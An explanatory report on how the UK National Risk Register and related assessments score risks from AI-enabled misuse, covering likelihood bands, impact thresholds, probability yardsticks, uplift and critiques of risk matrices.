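# How national risk registers and security risk assessments score AI-enabled misuse

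## How governments assess national risks

In a national risk assessment, a government identifies events that could seriously harm the country and judges how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. A national risk register is the resulting list, usually in a form the public can read. Typical entries include pandemics, floods, power failures, terrorist attacks and cyber attacks. Britain and the Netherlands pioneered public assessments in 2007 and 2008, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *National Risk Assessments*. The OECD's *National Risk Assessments* compares the practice of twenty member countries.

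The UK government assesses the most serious risks to the country in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which is internal and classified, and publishes a public version called the National Risk Register (NRR). It released the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July 2026 with a short companion for new readers, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which gives the number of risks as 95.

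Artificial intelligence is hard to place in such lists because they consist of events, and AI is a tool. AI-enabled misuse means deliberate harm by people who use an AI system to plan, prepare or carry it out. For example, a criminal might use a model to write malware, or a terrorist group might ask one for help growing a pathogen. The term excludes harm that an AI system causes against its operators' wishes. British officials treat that as a separate problem, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to major incidents involving autonomous AI agents.

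### What a register is for

Governments compile risk registers because they cannot prepare for everything. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* describes them as a way to decide what a country wants to protect, track the risks to it, and guide planning and investment. In Britain, each risk has a risk owner, the department or agency responsible for assessing it, and a common scale lets the centre of government compare risks owned by different departments, such as a flood and a terrorist attack. Businesses and charities are also meant to use the public version for planning, but many don't. Rebecca Mathews (2026), in *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*, cites Business Continuity Institute research in which only just over 40% of organisations used country or industry risk registers to look for coming threats.

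The entries in the 2023 register are scenarios, such as a cyber attack on water infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the register, describes these scenarios as a "cause-agnostic" basis for planning. This is practical because a hospital without drinking water needs tankers whether the cause was a burst main or a hacker, with or without an AI model. Officials look for consequences that many risks share and build national stockpiles and expert response teams to deal with them.

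This design makes the register less useful to anyone who wants to learn about AI. A planner can order antidotes without knowing how a poisoner learned chemistry, but an official deciding whether a company may release a model needs that information. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. At the top is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, which the register was not designed to supply.

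For each entry, the assessors write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after highly unlikely extremes are set aside. According to official guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), risks could not be compared if one department described its best case and another its worst. The scenario is not a forecast, as the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which applies a similar method to health hazards, states explicitly. So the likelihood given for "biological attack" in a register is the chance of one specified attack on a specified scale. It does not cover smaller attacks, which may be much more likely.

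### Scores, probabilities and expected losses

In the British method, likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period, and impact is the harm it would cause. Assessors estimate likelihood as a percentage and convert it into a score from 1 to 5, with each score covering a band of percentages. They rate the harm on seven dimensions, including deaths and damage to international relations, and combine the ratings into a single impact score, also from 1 to 5.

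Both scores are on ordered scales, where a 4 is worse than a 2 but not twice as bad. Each step up the British likelihood scale makes a risk roughly five times as likely, so a risk that moves from 2 to 4 has become about 25 times as likely. Averaging or multiplying these scores as if they were ordinary quantities produces a number with no clear meaning.

An expected loss is a quantity that one can add and multiply. It is the probability of an event times the harm the event would do. For several events, analysts add up the products, and the National Academies' *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* writes the total for biological agents as

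R = Σ pᵢ E(Cᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that someone uses agent i and E(Cᵢ) is the average consequence if they do.

Two attacks can receive the same scores even when one has ten times the expected deaths of the other. Suppose a likelihood score of 3 covers chances from 1% to 5%, as it does in Britain, and an impact score of 3 covers 100 to 1,000 deaths, a band invented for this example. Hypothetical attack A has a 1.5% chance of happening and would kill 200 people, so its expected deaths are 0.015 × 200 = 3. Hypothetical attack B has a 4% chance and would kill 750, so its expected deaths are 0.04 × 750 = 30. Both attacks score 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, so they would share a square on the chart.

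The US Department of Homeland Security gave two reasons for using relative rankings in its 2010 lexicon of risk terms, parts of which are reprinted in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, under *Return On Investment (Risk)*. When the inputs are very uncertain, a ranking may help decision makers more than a figure for lives lost per year. A ranking can also convey the point without disclosing classified information. However, the department said that a relative value is meaningful only in comparison with other values constructed in a similar way. A 4 on the British scale may therefore not be comparable to a 4 on another country's five-point scale.

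The assessment period matters as much as the likelihood band. British assessors look two years ahead for malicious risks and five years ahead for the rest, on the grounds that malicious threats can change much more quickly. A 10% chance over two years therefore gets the same score as a 10% chance over five, although, if the danger is steady, the first is about 5.1% a year and the second about 2.1%. The danger from AI may not be steady. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, with the most recent models well above that trend. At that rate, the length would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. Task length is not a measure of risk, but estimates of AI-assisted hacking will date quickly, so they need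 to state when they were made and what period they cover.

Probabilistic scoring suits acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as attacks or floods. It suits chronic risks much less well. These are long-term problems that gradually weaken security, the economy or ways of life, and it is hard to say what it would mean for one to "happen at least once in five years". The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* therefore uses scenarios and descriptions of trends instead. Chronic risks can also make acute risks more likely. For example, climate change makes floods more frequent, and AI might do the same for attacks.

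### Threat, risk and uplift

Security analysts distinguish between threats and risks, which mean much the same thing in ordinary speech. The Department of Homeland Security's lexicon, reprinted in FEMA's *Definitions*, defines a threat as a person, action or occurrence with the potential to do harm, and risk as the potential for an unwanted outcome, which depends on both likelihood and consequences. The department's working formula made risk a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found numerous shortcomings in how the department applied it.

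A threat assessment is a judgement of what adversaries intend and are able to do, and it usually doesn't include a measure of expected harm. Much of what governments publish about AI and weapons is threat assessment. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, opened an AI threat centre in October 2026 and warned about AI and biological weapons, according to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026). The Commons committee cites the annual threat update from the same week, in which MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. That interest is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show whether an attempt would succeed or how many people would die if it did.

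Probabilities can also mislead if readers confuse conditional and absolute ones. Vulnerability to deliberate attack is usually measured as the likelihood that an attack succeeds "given that it is attempted", according to a Homeland Security lexicon passage reprinted in the IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)*. This is a conditional probability, the chance that an event happens if something else is assumed. An absolute probability is the chance that the event happens in a stated period, with all causes and conditions included. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance of success given an attempt gives the absolute chance of a successful attack.

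Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do harm, compared with the same person without it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that some group will try to release a pathogen in the next two years, and that the group would succeed 10% of the time without AI and 30% of the time with it. The uplift is large because AI triples the group's chance of success, while the absolute probability of a successful release rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Both descriptions are correct, but they leave very different impressions. The calculation also assumes that AI has no effect on whether anyone tries, which could easily be wrong, because people who think they can succeed have more reason to try.

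### Words for probability

Intelligence agencies mostly express likelihood in words, and a probability yardstick is an official table that matches these words to percentage ranges. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the first British yardstick in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. The current version appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which defends using words on the grounds that most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The American equivalent is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It offers two sets of terms for the same ranges and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them.

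| UK phrase | UK range | US phrase (either term) | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | Almost no chance / remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely / improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely / probable | 55–80% |
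| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely / highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% |

The rows pair British and American terms by rank only, so the percentages in a row can differ. British analysts would call an event with a 42% chance a "realistic possibility", while American analysts would call it "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them and the American ranges have none. Both systems separate likelihood from confidence, which is how sound the basis for a judgement is. British analysts give confidence its own rating of high, moderate or low, and American analysts must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A former analyst estimated in The Cipher Brief that analysts use the American directive's standards less than 30 percent of the time.

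The yardsticks are less useful for catastrophes because they distinguish poorly between very unlikely events. The three lowest likelihood scores in the British register all fall within "remote chance", so the phrase covers both a 0.1% event and a 4% event. The American table has no phrase for anything below 1%. Each phrase's probability range also applies only to the event being described. If an analyst writes that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI for phishing emails, the 80% to 90% range is the chance of that use, not the chance of a disaster.

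### Three ways AI can enter a register

A register can give AI its own entry, with a scenario such as "AI-assisted biological attack" and separate scores. This gives the clearest figure, but it overlaps with the biological attack entry that most registers already have, and a careless reader may count the same attack twice. Governments can also keep such entries in a different register. An MP asked whether the next National Risk Register (NRR) would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register that includes those scenarios.

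AI can instead be treated as a factor that changes existing entries. The UK government's guide does this for cyber attacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and easier for less skilled attackers to carry out. The approach suits a cause-agnostic register, but the score doesn't show how much AI contributes to the risk. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 1.5% to 4%, the likelihood would more than double but the UK score would stay at 3, whereas a much smaller rise, from 0.9% to 1.1%, would move the score from 2 to 3. Outsiders can't work out AI's effect unless the assessors publish the likelihood with and without it.

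The remaining option is to treat AI as a background trend. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* does this by including AI among 26 long-term risks, without giving it a probability. The options can overlap, because British risk owners must also give evidence of how chronic risks such as AI interact with acute events, so a trend can become a factor in the scores they give.

Before setting any two figures on AI-enabled misuse side by side, a reader needs to know five things about each:

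- Which event does the figure describe? It might be a worst-case attack, any attack at all, or merely an attempt.
- Which period does it cover, and starting when?
- Whose harm counts? British scoring focuses mainly on effects within the UK even when the event happens abroad, so it is no match for an estimate of deaths worldwide.
- What role does AI play? The figure may assume that the attacker uses AI, include AI among many causes, or measure only the uplift.
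- Has anyone published a number, and is it a score, a probability or an expected loss?

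## The UK National Risk Register and its scores

The British government publishes enough of its scoring method for outsiders to work out what a score means and how far AI could change a risk without changing its score. The fullest account is in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023*, the first edition to follow the structure and content of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, counted 89 risks in it, up from 38 in the previous edition in 2020, in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*.

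### Writing the scenario

The risk owner consults experts, collects data and writes the reasonable worst-case scenario. According to older guidance for risk owners, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, a scenario may be as specific as an event in London, even though some form of the same event could strike another city with a different likelihood and impact. Departments add further scenarios only when another version would do substantially different harm or need significantly different planning.

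The 2023 entry for a cyber attack on gas infrastructure is typical. Attackers disable a system critical to gas transmission, homes in the affected region lose gas, and some people die for lack of heating or medical treatment. Power stations may also run short of gas, which could cause rolling three-hour power cuts. Repairs take about three months. The entry for a conventional attack on the gas network, presumably with explosives or similar weapons, describes almost the same consequences in almost the same words. Either entry would cover an attack planned with an AI model.

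### Estimating the likelihood

The risk owner next estimates the scenario's likelihood. The 2023 edition lengthened the assessment period to five years for accidents and natural hazards, on the grounds that officials could assess them with confidence over the longer time, and left it at two years for malicious risks. Officials convert the estimated percentage into a score:

| Likelihood score | Chance in the period | Matching phrases on the probability yardstick |
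|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" |
| 4 | 5–25% | "highly unlikely" |
| 3 | 1–5% | "remote chance" |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | "remote chance" |
| 1 | under 0.2% | "remote chance" |

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because, according to the government, every risk in the NSRA is relatively unlikely. This means a 26% chance and a 95% chance get the same score.

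For a flood or a rail accident, officials work from data and models. There is less historical data on attacks, and a large-scale CBRN attack has never happened in Britain, so they instead assess hostile actors' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. They combine these judgements into one percentage, but the published method includes no formula for doing so.

AI could affect capability, intent and vulnerability. Help from AI raises an attacker's capability and may strengthen their intent. A model that finds software flaws makes organisations more vulnerable if they are slow to fix those flaws, and less vulnerable if they use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

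The government uses the intelligence agencies' probability yardstick to calculate likelihood scores for malicious risks. "Remote chance" on that yardstick is so broad that if an analyst reports only that phrase, the risk owner can't tell whether to score the risk 1 or 3.

### Scoring the harm

Assessors rate the scenario's harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international order, and behaviour, which includes public outrage. The 2023 edition gives example thresholds for a few of the indicators, including deaths and economic cost:

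| Impact score | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

Each one-point increase in score raises the threshold for deaths roughly fivefold and the threshold for cost tenfold. Score 1 starts at one death or about £1 million, and score 5 starts at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, so the equivalent cost per death rises from £1 million to £10 million. This affects any comparison between a cyber attack, which mostly costs money, and a biological attack, which mostly kills people, though officials may never have intended the figures as an exchange rate.

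The deaths column also stops at 1,000, so if AI raised the death toll of a biological attack from 2,000 to 20,000, the impact score would still be 5.

In 2023 the government said only that assessors combine the seven ratings into a single score. According to its guide to the 2026 edition, the most severe consequences drive the result, so a very bad rating on one dimension can put a risk at the top of the scale. This seems to have happened to the loss of drinking water, which moved from the lowest of the five impact rows in 2023 to the highest in 2026 because further analysis found much more significant effects on essential services than officials had expected. The danger probably did not grow that much in three years. A score can change because assessors have learned more about a risk, and the same could be true of any future rise in the scores for cyber or biological attacks.

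### Expert challenge and uncertainty

Panels of specialists then review the work. In 2023 they came from government, industry, charities and academia, with separate groups for subjects such as cyber and CBRN risks. Each panel now has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The 2023 edition lists five tasks for the experts, including finding areas of uncertainty and resolving inconsistencies in how departments score impact, but none mentions likelihood by name. The omission may be an accident of drafting, but for attacks, likelihood is harder to score than impact, and outside experts are less likely to have seen the intelligence needed to judge it.

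Scores also carry a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result. In the individual entries, lines extend from the plotted dot to show how far the likelihood and impact might vary, but the summary matrix, the chart that most readers see, shows only the dots. In the 2026 edition, for example, "digital resilience failure", an entry based on the lessons of the CrowdStrike IT outage of July 2024, has a dot at a 5–25% likelihood and a significant impact. The range around it runs from 1% to more than 25% and from moderate to catastrophic, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. That covers three of the five likelihood bands and three of the five impact levels.

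### What the 2026 edition scores

The edition of 14 July 2026 has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, for a total of 95. Seven risks are new, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). They include cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The press release cites "a rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence" as background to these additions. Officials removed the entry on disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies less on Russian gas.

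All three new cyber attacks have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which, according to Infosecurity Magazine, means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. In the data-centre scenario, attackers break into one or more shared facilities and steal customer records and intellectual property. Some of the information takes years to restore. In the water scenario, they plant destructive malware in a company's control systems, and recovery takes several months.

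The new entry on interference in democratic processes covers a looser group of threats: attacks on election infrastructure, a deteriorating online information space, harassment of candidates or voters, leaks of hacked material, and foreign involvement in any of these. AI could plausibly contribute to most of them. But a single likelihood for the whole group would be hard to interpret, because harassment of candidates occurs at nearly every election and a successful attack on the count would be extremely rare.

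The matrix in the UK government's guide shows the positions of the main attack entries. The last column converts the two-year probability into a yearly one, assuming the risk stays constant.

| Entry in the 2026 edition | Impact | Chance over two years | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places | 4 (significant) | over 25% | over 13% |
| 7: CBRN attack | 5 (catastrophic) | under 1% | under 0.5% |
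| 8: CBRN attack | 2 (limited) | 5–25% | 2.5–13% |
| 9: CBRN attack | 4 (significant) | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 10: conventional attacks on infrastructure | 4 (significant) | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 11: cyber attacks | 3 (moderate) | 5–25% | 2.5–13% |

In 2023, CBRN entries 7, 8 and 9 were smaller, medium and larger attacks, with limited, moderate and catastrophic impacts. In 2026 the catastrophic entry is number 7, and the guide does not name the three separately. Officials more likely reordered or redrew the list than raised entry 7 from limited to catastrophic, so comparing the editions by entry number is unreliable. The safest comparison is between the mildest entries, which have a limited impact and a 5–25% likelihood in both editions.

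The register attributes none of these scores to AI. The contents lists of the 2023 and 2025 editions include no AI entry, and the government's account of the 2026 changes doesn't mention one. AI counts as a chronic risk, and the register does not score chronic risks. Officials monitor AI's effect on the entries, but the guide gives no figure for how much of the 5–25% likelihood for cyber attacks is due to AI.

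A further problem is that the register divides biological risks by cause. The 2026 edition gives a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%, assuming that up to half the population falls ill. The entry is separate from the CBRN attacks, and its place among the health risks in earlier editions suggests that officials treat it as a non-malicious risk, which would make its period five years. If someone released an engineered virus that spread around the world, hospitals would face the "disease X" scenario, but the probability of the release would fall under the CBRN attacks, which are scored over two years. A reader can't add the two entries to get the chance of a pandemic from any cause.

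The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published a second official assessment, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, in June 2026, which covers natural disease in more detail. It looks five years ahead and includes a selection of the most significant health risks. The agency judges respiratory infections with pandemic potential to be the greatest threat. As UKHSA explained at the launch, the hazards are grouped into seven themes, most of them based on how a disease spreads, and none is named for deliberate release. The HSRA is little help to a reader looking for a figure on AI-assisted biological attacks.

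### How far a risk can move inside its band

If an AI model triples the chance of an attack, whether the score changes depends on the starting chance, because the upper edge of each of the three middle bands is five times the lower edge. A rise from 0.25% to 0.75% leaves the score at 2, but a rise from 0.4% to 1.2% moves it to 3.

Outsiders know the band but not the position inside it. One reasonable way to handle this ignorance is to treat all positions as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. On this assumption a risk in the 1–5% band is as likely to lie between 1% and 2% as between 2% and 4%, which suits a scale built on multiples. Call the lower edge of the band a and the starting probability p, and define

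x = ln(p/a) / ln 5,

which runs from 0 at the bottom of the band to 1 at the top. Multiplying p by a factor m adds ln m / ln 5 to x. The risk leaves the band if the new value exceeds 1. Because every starting value of x is equally likely, the chance of this, for any m between 1 and 5, is

ln m / ln 5.

| AI multiplies the attack's likelihood by | Chance that the score rises |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6% |
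| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 100% |

So if AI doubled the likelihood of an attack, its likelihood score in the register would more likely than not stay the same. This result depends on where in the band risks are assumed to start. If every percentage in the band were equally likely instead, more risks would start near the top, and a doubling would raise the score about 63% of the time and a tripling about 83%.

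The top and bottom bands are even less sensitive to changes in likelihood. A risk already above 25% is in the top band, so its score cannot rise. The bottom band starts at zero, so the likelihood of an attack could increase a hundredfold, from 0.001% to 0.1%, and its score would still be 1. Catastrophic biological attacks, which many people worry about most in connection with AI, may fall in this band. The catastrophic CBRN entry in the 2026 edition has a likelihood somewhere below 1%.

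Cyber attacks on infrastructure had a moderate impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% in 2023, and entry 11 has the same scores in 2026. During those three years AI models became far better at hacking. The likelihood could have risen from 6% to 24% without changing the score. It could also have stayed the same, if better defences cancelled out the attackers' gains, or fallen. The scenarios behind the entry have changed too, which makes the comparison even less exact.

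The edition in between, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), adds little. It came out in January 2025 and was the first to draw on a "dynamic" NSRA, in which officials reassess risks as often as they need to instead of all at once. According to its table of key changes since August 2023, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, and the score for disruption to global oil routes rose from 2 to 3. Officials also rewrote the scenarios for cyber attacks on health care and on transport. The table lists no new score for cyber or CBRN attacks. The edition contained only the first updates under the new process, so officials may not yet have reassessed some risks.

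A growing danger can also escape notice when its scenario changes. AI might make larger attacks feasible as well as making existing kinds more frequent, and the risk owner could then rewrite the scenario around a larger attack that is less likely than the old one. For example, a hypothetical scenario with 500 deaths and a 3% chance scores 3 for likelihood and, on deaths alone, 4 for impact. If the owner replaces it with one that has 3,000 deaths and a 0.9% chance, the scores become 2 and 5. The likelihood score falls even though expected deaths rise from 15 to 27. Anyone comparing likelihood scores over time needs to check that the scenario is still the same.

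### Criticisms of the matrix

Many organisations plot likelihood against impact on a grid called a risk matrix. The best-known critique of this practice is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that it performs worst when severe events are also rare. He argued that it can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

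Under the published British thresholds, an attack with fewer expected deaths can look worse on the chart than one with more. An attack with a 5% chance of killing 201 people and another with a 24% chance of killing 200 both score 4 for likelihood. The first scores 4 for impact and the second scores 3, so the first looks worse, even though its expected deaths are about 10 and those of the second are 48.

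In the 2026 CBRN entries, likelihood falls as harm rises, which is the pattern that troubled Cox most. If deaths alone had set the impact scores, the limited attack would have expected deaths of between 0.45 (a 5% chance of nine deaths) and 10 (a 25% chance of 40). For the significant attack, the range would be about 2 to 50. The catastrophic attack has no upper limit on deaths and no lower limit on probability, so its expected deaths could be a fraction of one or many hundreds. Any of the three could therefore deserve the most money, and the matrix does not show which one does.

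Officials use the register to decide what the country must be able to cope with, not to rank expected deaths, and a list of plausible emergencies with rough sizes is enough for that. The Cabinet Office describes it as a planning tool that is "not intended to be a prediction of future events". The British matrix is also better than those with only colours or words on their axes, because the government publishes the percentages and some of the thresholds, without which the calculations above would be impossible. The scores are adequate for emergency planning, but that does not justify quoting them as evidence of how dangerous AI has become.

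Averaging is harder to defend. For the most sensitive risks, including CBRN attacks and cyber attacks on infrastructure, the government groups several scenarios and plots their average scores. In 2023 it did this so that it could publish something without revealing sensitive information. A group might, for example, contain one scenario with a 0.5% chance of killing 5,000 people (likelihood 2, impact 5) and another with a 10% chance of killing five (likelihood 4, impact 1). The average is 3 for both likelihood and impact, which would suggest something like a 2.5% chance of 100 deaths. That describes neither scenario, and it implies 2.5 expected deaths when the two together have 25.5.

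An average also does not give the chance that at least one attack in the group happens. The 2023 edition describes cyber attacks on seven kinds of infrastructure, from gas and electricity to transport and telecommunications. If each had a 5% chance over two years and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 30%, enough for the top score. They are not independent, because a tool that helps attackers break into one kind of control system may well help with the others. Averaging may also affect the three new cyber entries of 2026. They have identical scores, in the same square as entry 11, which could be a single average reported three times if officials still group these risks as they did in 2023.

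### The choice of scenario and the length of the period

Planning for one scenario per risk is dangerous if the real event turns out differently, as Covid-19 did. Before 2023 the pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza, and the government expected a plan for influenza to overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads through the air. After the pandemic it replaced the scenario with a more generic one, and the Cabinet Office now says its approach includes all five routes by which diseases spread. In the 2025 edition the government also said it would use multiple, varied scenarios when assessing impacts. A list of familiar scenarios would have the same weakness if an attacker used AI to try something new. General stockpiles and response teams would help only to the extent that the consequences were familiar.

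In the two years before the 2023 edition, the government carried out what it called the most substantial review of the NSRA since its inception. The Royal Academy of Engineering provided outside challenge, and officials drew on a House of Lords special inquiry into risk assessment and planning. The Lords committee had reported in 2021 on how the country prepares for extreme risks, and criticised the system as too centralised and opaque. According to the UK government's summary of the changes, officials extended the period over which non-malicious risks are assessed, added a measure of the government's own ability to deliver services, took chronic risks out of the assessment, and declassified more information than before. The summary doesn't attribute particular changes to the Academy or the committee.

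The register still assesses malicious risks over a two-year period, so an assessment made in 2026 does not cover attacks in 2029. Because some preparations take longer than two years, a government that waits for an AI capability to fall within that period may not have time to build defences against it.

Removing chronic risks from the NSRA also removed a method that could have suited AI-enabled misuse. The older guidance from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry dates from when the NSRA still included chronic risks, such as modern slavery and child sexual exploitation. Under it, departments were supposed to write the scenario for such a problem as an increase or decrease in the risk over a specified period. A scenario for AI-enabled misuse might have read "the number of serious cyber attacks doubles within two years because of AI", and the owner would have had to put a probability on it. The government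 separated the two kinds of risk because emergency planners need a list of events they may have to respond to, and a doubling in the rate of attacks is not such an event.

### What the public version leaves out

The register contains less than the NSRA, although the government describes its approach as "transparent by default". The register omits a small number of highly sensitive risks and describes others without scoring them. The 2023 edition, for example, includes a conventional attack on the UK mainland and an attack on a NATO ally but plots neither on the matrix. The entry on malicious drone incidents had a matrix in 2023, but officials removed it in 2025.

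For grouped risks, readers see the average score and a general description. The 2023 text on biological attacks describes a smaller, targeted release and a larger, widespread one, which could have "catastrophic impacts". It does not name the agents or give separate probabilities for the two. The register also distinguishes between the release of a toxic chemical in an enclosed space and in the open, again without separate scores. Readers would need these missing details to judge whether AI affects the risk, since a model might help a lot with one agent and hardly at all with another.

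The public version can also lag behind the classified one. A document published by UK Parliament describes a cyber attack on the police as a new risk that officials were adding to the NSRA but that was "not yet in the public version". In that scenario, malware or ransomware spreads through critical policing systems and rapidly affects every force in the country, or a critical number in one region. The entry became public in July 2026.

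The government does not publish the percentages behind the likelihood scores or the evidence on AI that risk owners must now supply. The 2026 guide requires evidence but not a number, so some departments may have estimated how much AI adds to the chance of a cyber or biological attack, while others may have only described the effect in words.

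## AI as a long-term risk in UK government assessments

AI has no score in the National Risk Register because the British government classes it as a chronic risk and scores only acute ones. The classification was less definite when AI first appeared in the register, in August 2023. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that this edition described AI's effects as "spanning chronic and acute" and gave harmful misinformation and lower economic competitiveness as examples. The same edition dropped chronic risks because the government had decided, unlike in 2020, to cover only risks that need an emergency response (Professional Security, *UK risk register digest*). By July 2026, the government's guide to the register listed AI simply as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

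Officials score attacks but not the AI that may help people carry them out, just as they score floods but not climate change. This is a reasonable way to organise a list of emergencies, but AI fits badly among the chronic risks in one respect. The guide describes chronic risks as gradually wearing the country down over many years, whereas AI's hacking ability has changed a great deal in less than two years, which is as far ahead as officials look when they score attacks.

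The 2023 edition removed chronic risks, and the government published a separate assessment of them, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, 23 months later, on 8 July 2025. CLTR had said the removal made a timely and thorough assessment important, and had asked for one that included extreme risks and looked 15 to 25 years ahead.

### How officials assess chronic risks

The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed the method together. The analysis covers 26 risks under seven themes: security, technology and cyber security, geopolitics, the environment, society, biosecurity and the economy. The UK government says in the analysis that "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" work less well for chronic risks because these risks are so systemic and enduring.

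Officials began by reviewing the literature on each risk, and experts inside and outside government challenged their findings. Officials then explored how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where there were none, holding workshops. Next, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. Each entry has a summary of current evidence, examples of vulnerabilities and countermeasures, "short-term trajectories" and "longer-term uncertainties", and a chart of links to other risks.

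The result is better suited to planning exercises than to ranking risks. The government suggests that readers choose several chronic risks, even at random, write a short scenario in which they combine, and follow the consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. In one of its examples, attackers use AI to design ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Firms try to hire more defenders, but too few people have the skills, so many firms stay vulnerable. A company could use this exercise to find where it is short of staff, but not to estimate how often such an attack would happen.

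### What the analysis contains on misuse

The AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Much of it concerns problems other than misuse, such as biased decisions, job losses and energy consumption. The misuses it names include disinformation, cyber attacks, fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material. Other entries cover misuse as well, and they place it at different distances in time:

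| Entry | Misuse described | When |
|---|---|---|
| Organised crime | Fake videos of celebrities draw victims into scam investments | already happening |
| Fraud and illicit finance | Scam attempts become more numerous and more convincing | short term |
| AI | Easier access to AI, especially open-source models, helps less sophisticated attackers | short term |
| Terrorism | Terrorists turn to more sophisticated and technical methods | longer term |

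These timings are compatible because a fraudster may need only a convincing video, while a terrorist group planning a biological attack needs materials, a place to work and people with practical skill.

The AI entry gives no likelihood or impact score for any of this, and a reader can't infer one from the wording. Its sentences on misuse mostly use "could", "can" and "may", which have no percentage range on the government's probability yardstick. The entry does use "likely", but about productivity gains. Its most prominent figure is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, or grows 8-fold to 16-fold a year. This figure, which the government took from a 2023 review, measures an input to AI that could grow quickly whether or not anyone used the resulting models to do harm.

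The terrorism entry has more useful numbers. Nine attacks killed six people in the UK between 2018 and 2023, and attackers used blades or blunt weapons in almost 80% of attacks since 2018. The government attributes the turn to knives and cars to controls on firearms and on the ingredients of explosives, which suggests that attackers use whatever is easiest to get. People who attack with knives may have little use for an AI model now, but some might switch again if AI made complicated methods easier. They would still need materials that a model can't supply. Nine attacks are also far too few to infer much about the chance of a rare catastrophe.

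### The link back to the scored register

The chart in the AI entry connects AI to seven other risks. Two of them, CBRN attacks and cyber attacks, are acute risks in the register. The chart includes CBRN attacks because frontier AI may help someone design a biological weapon. At every update of the NSRA and the register, risk owners must provide evidence of how chronic risks affect acute events. For AI, this rule matters most to the owners of the CBRN and cyber attack risks.

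Readers can check that the rule exists and that officials think AI matters to both risks. The government does not publish the evidence, so they can't tell whether it changed a score.

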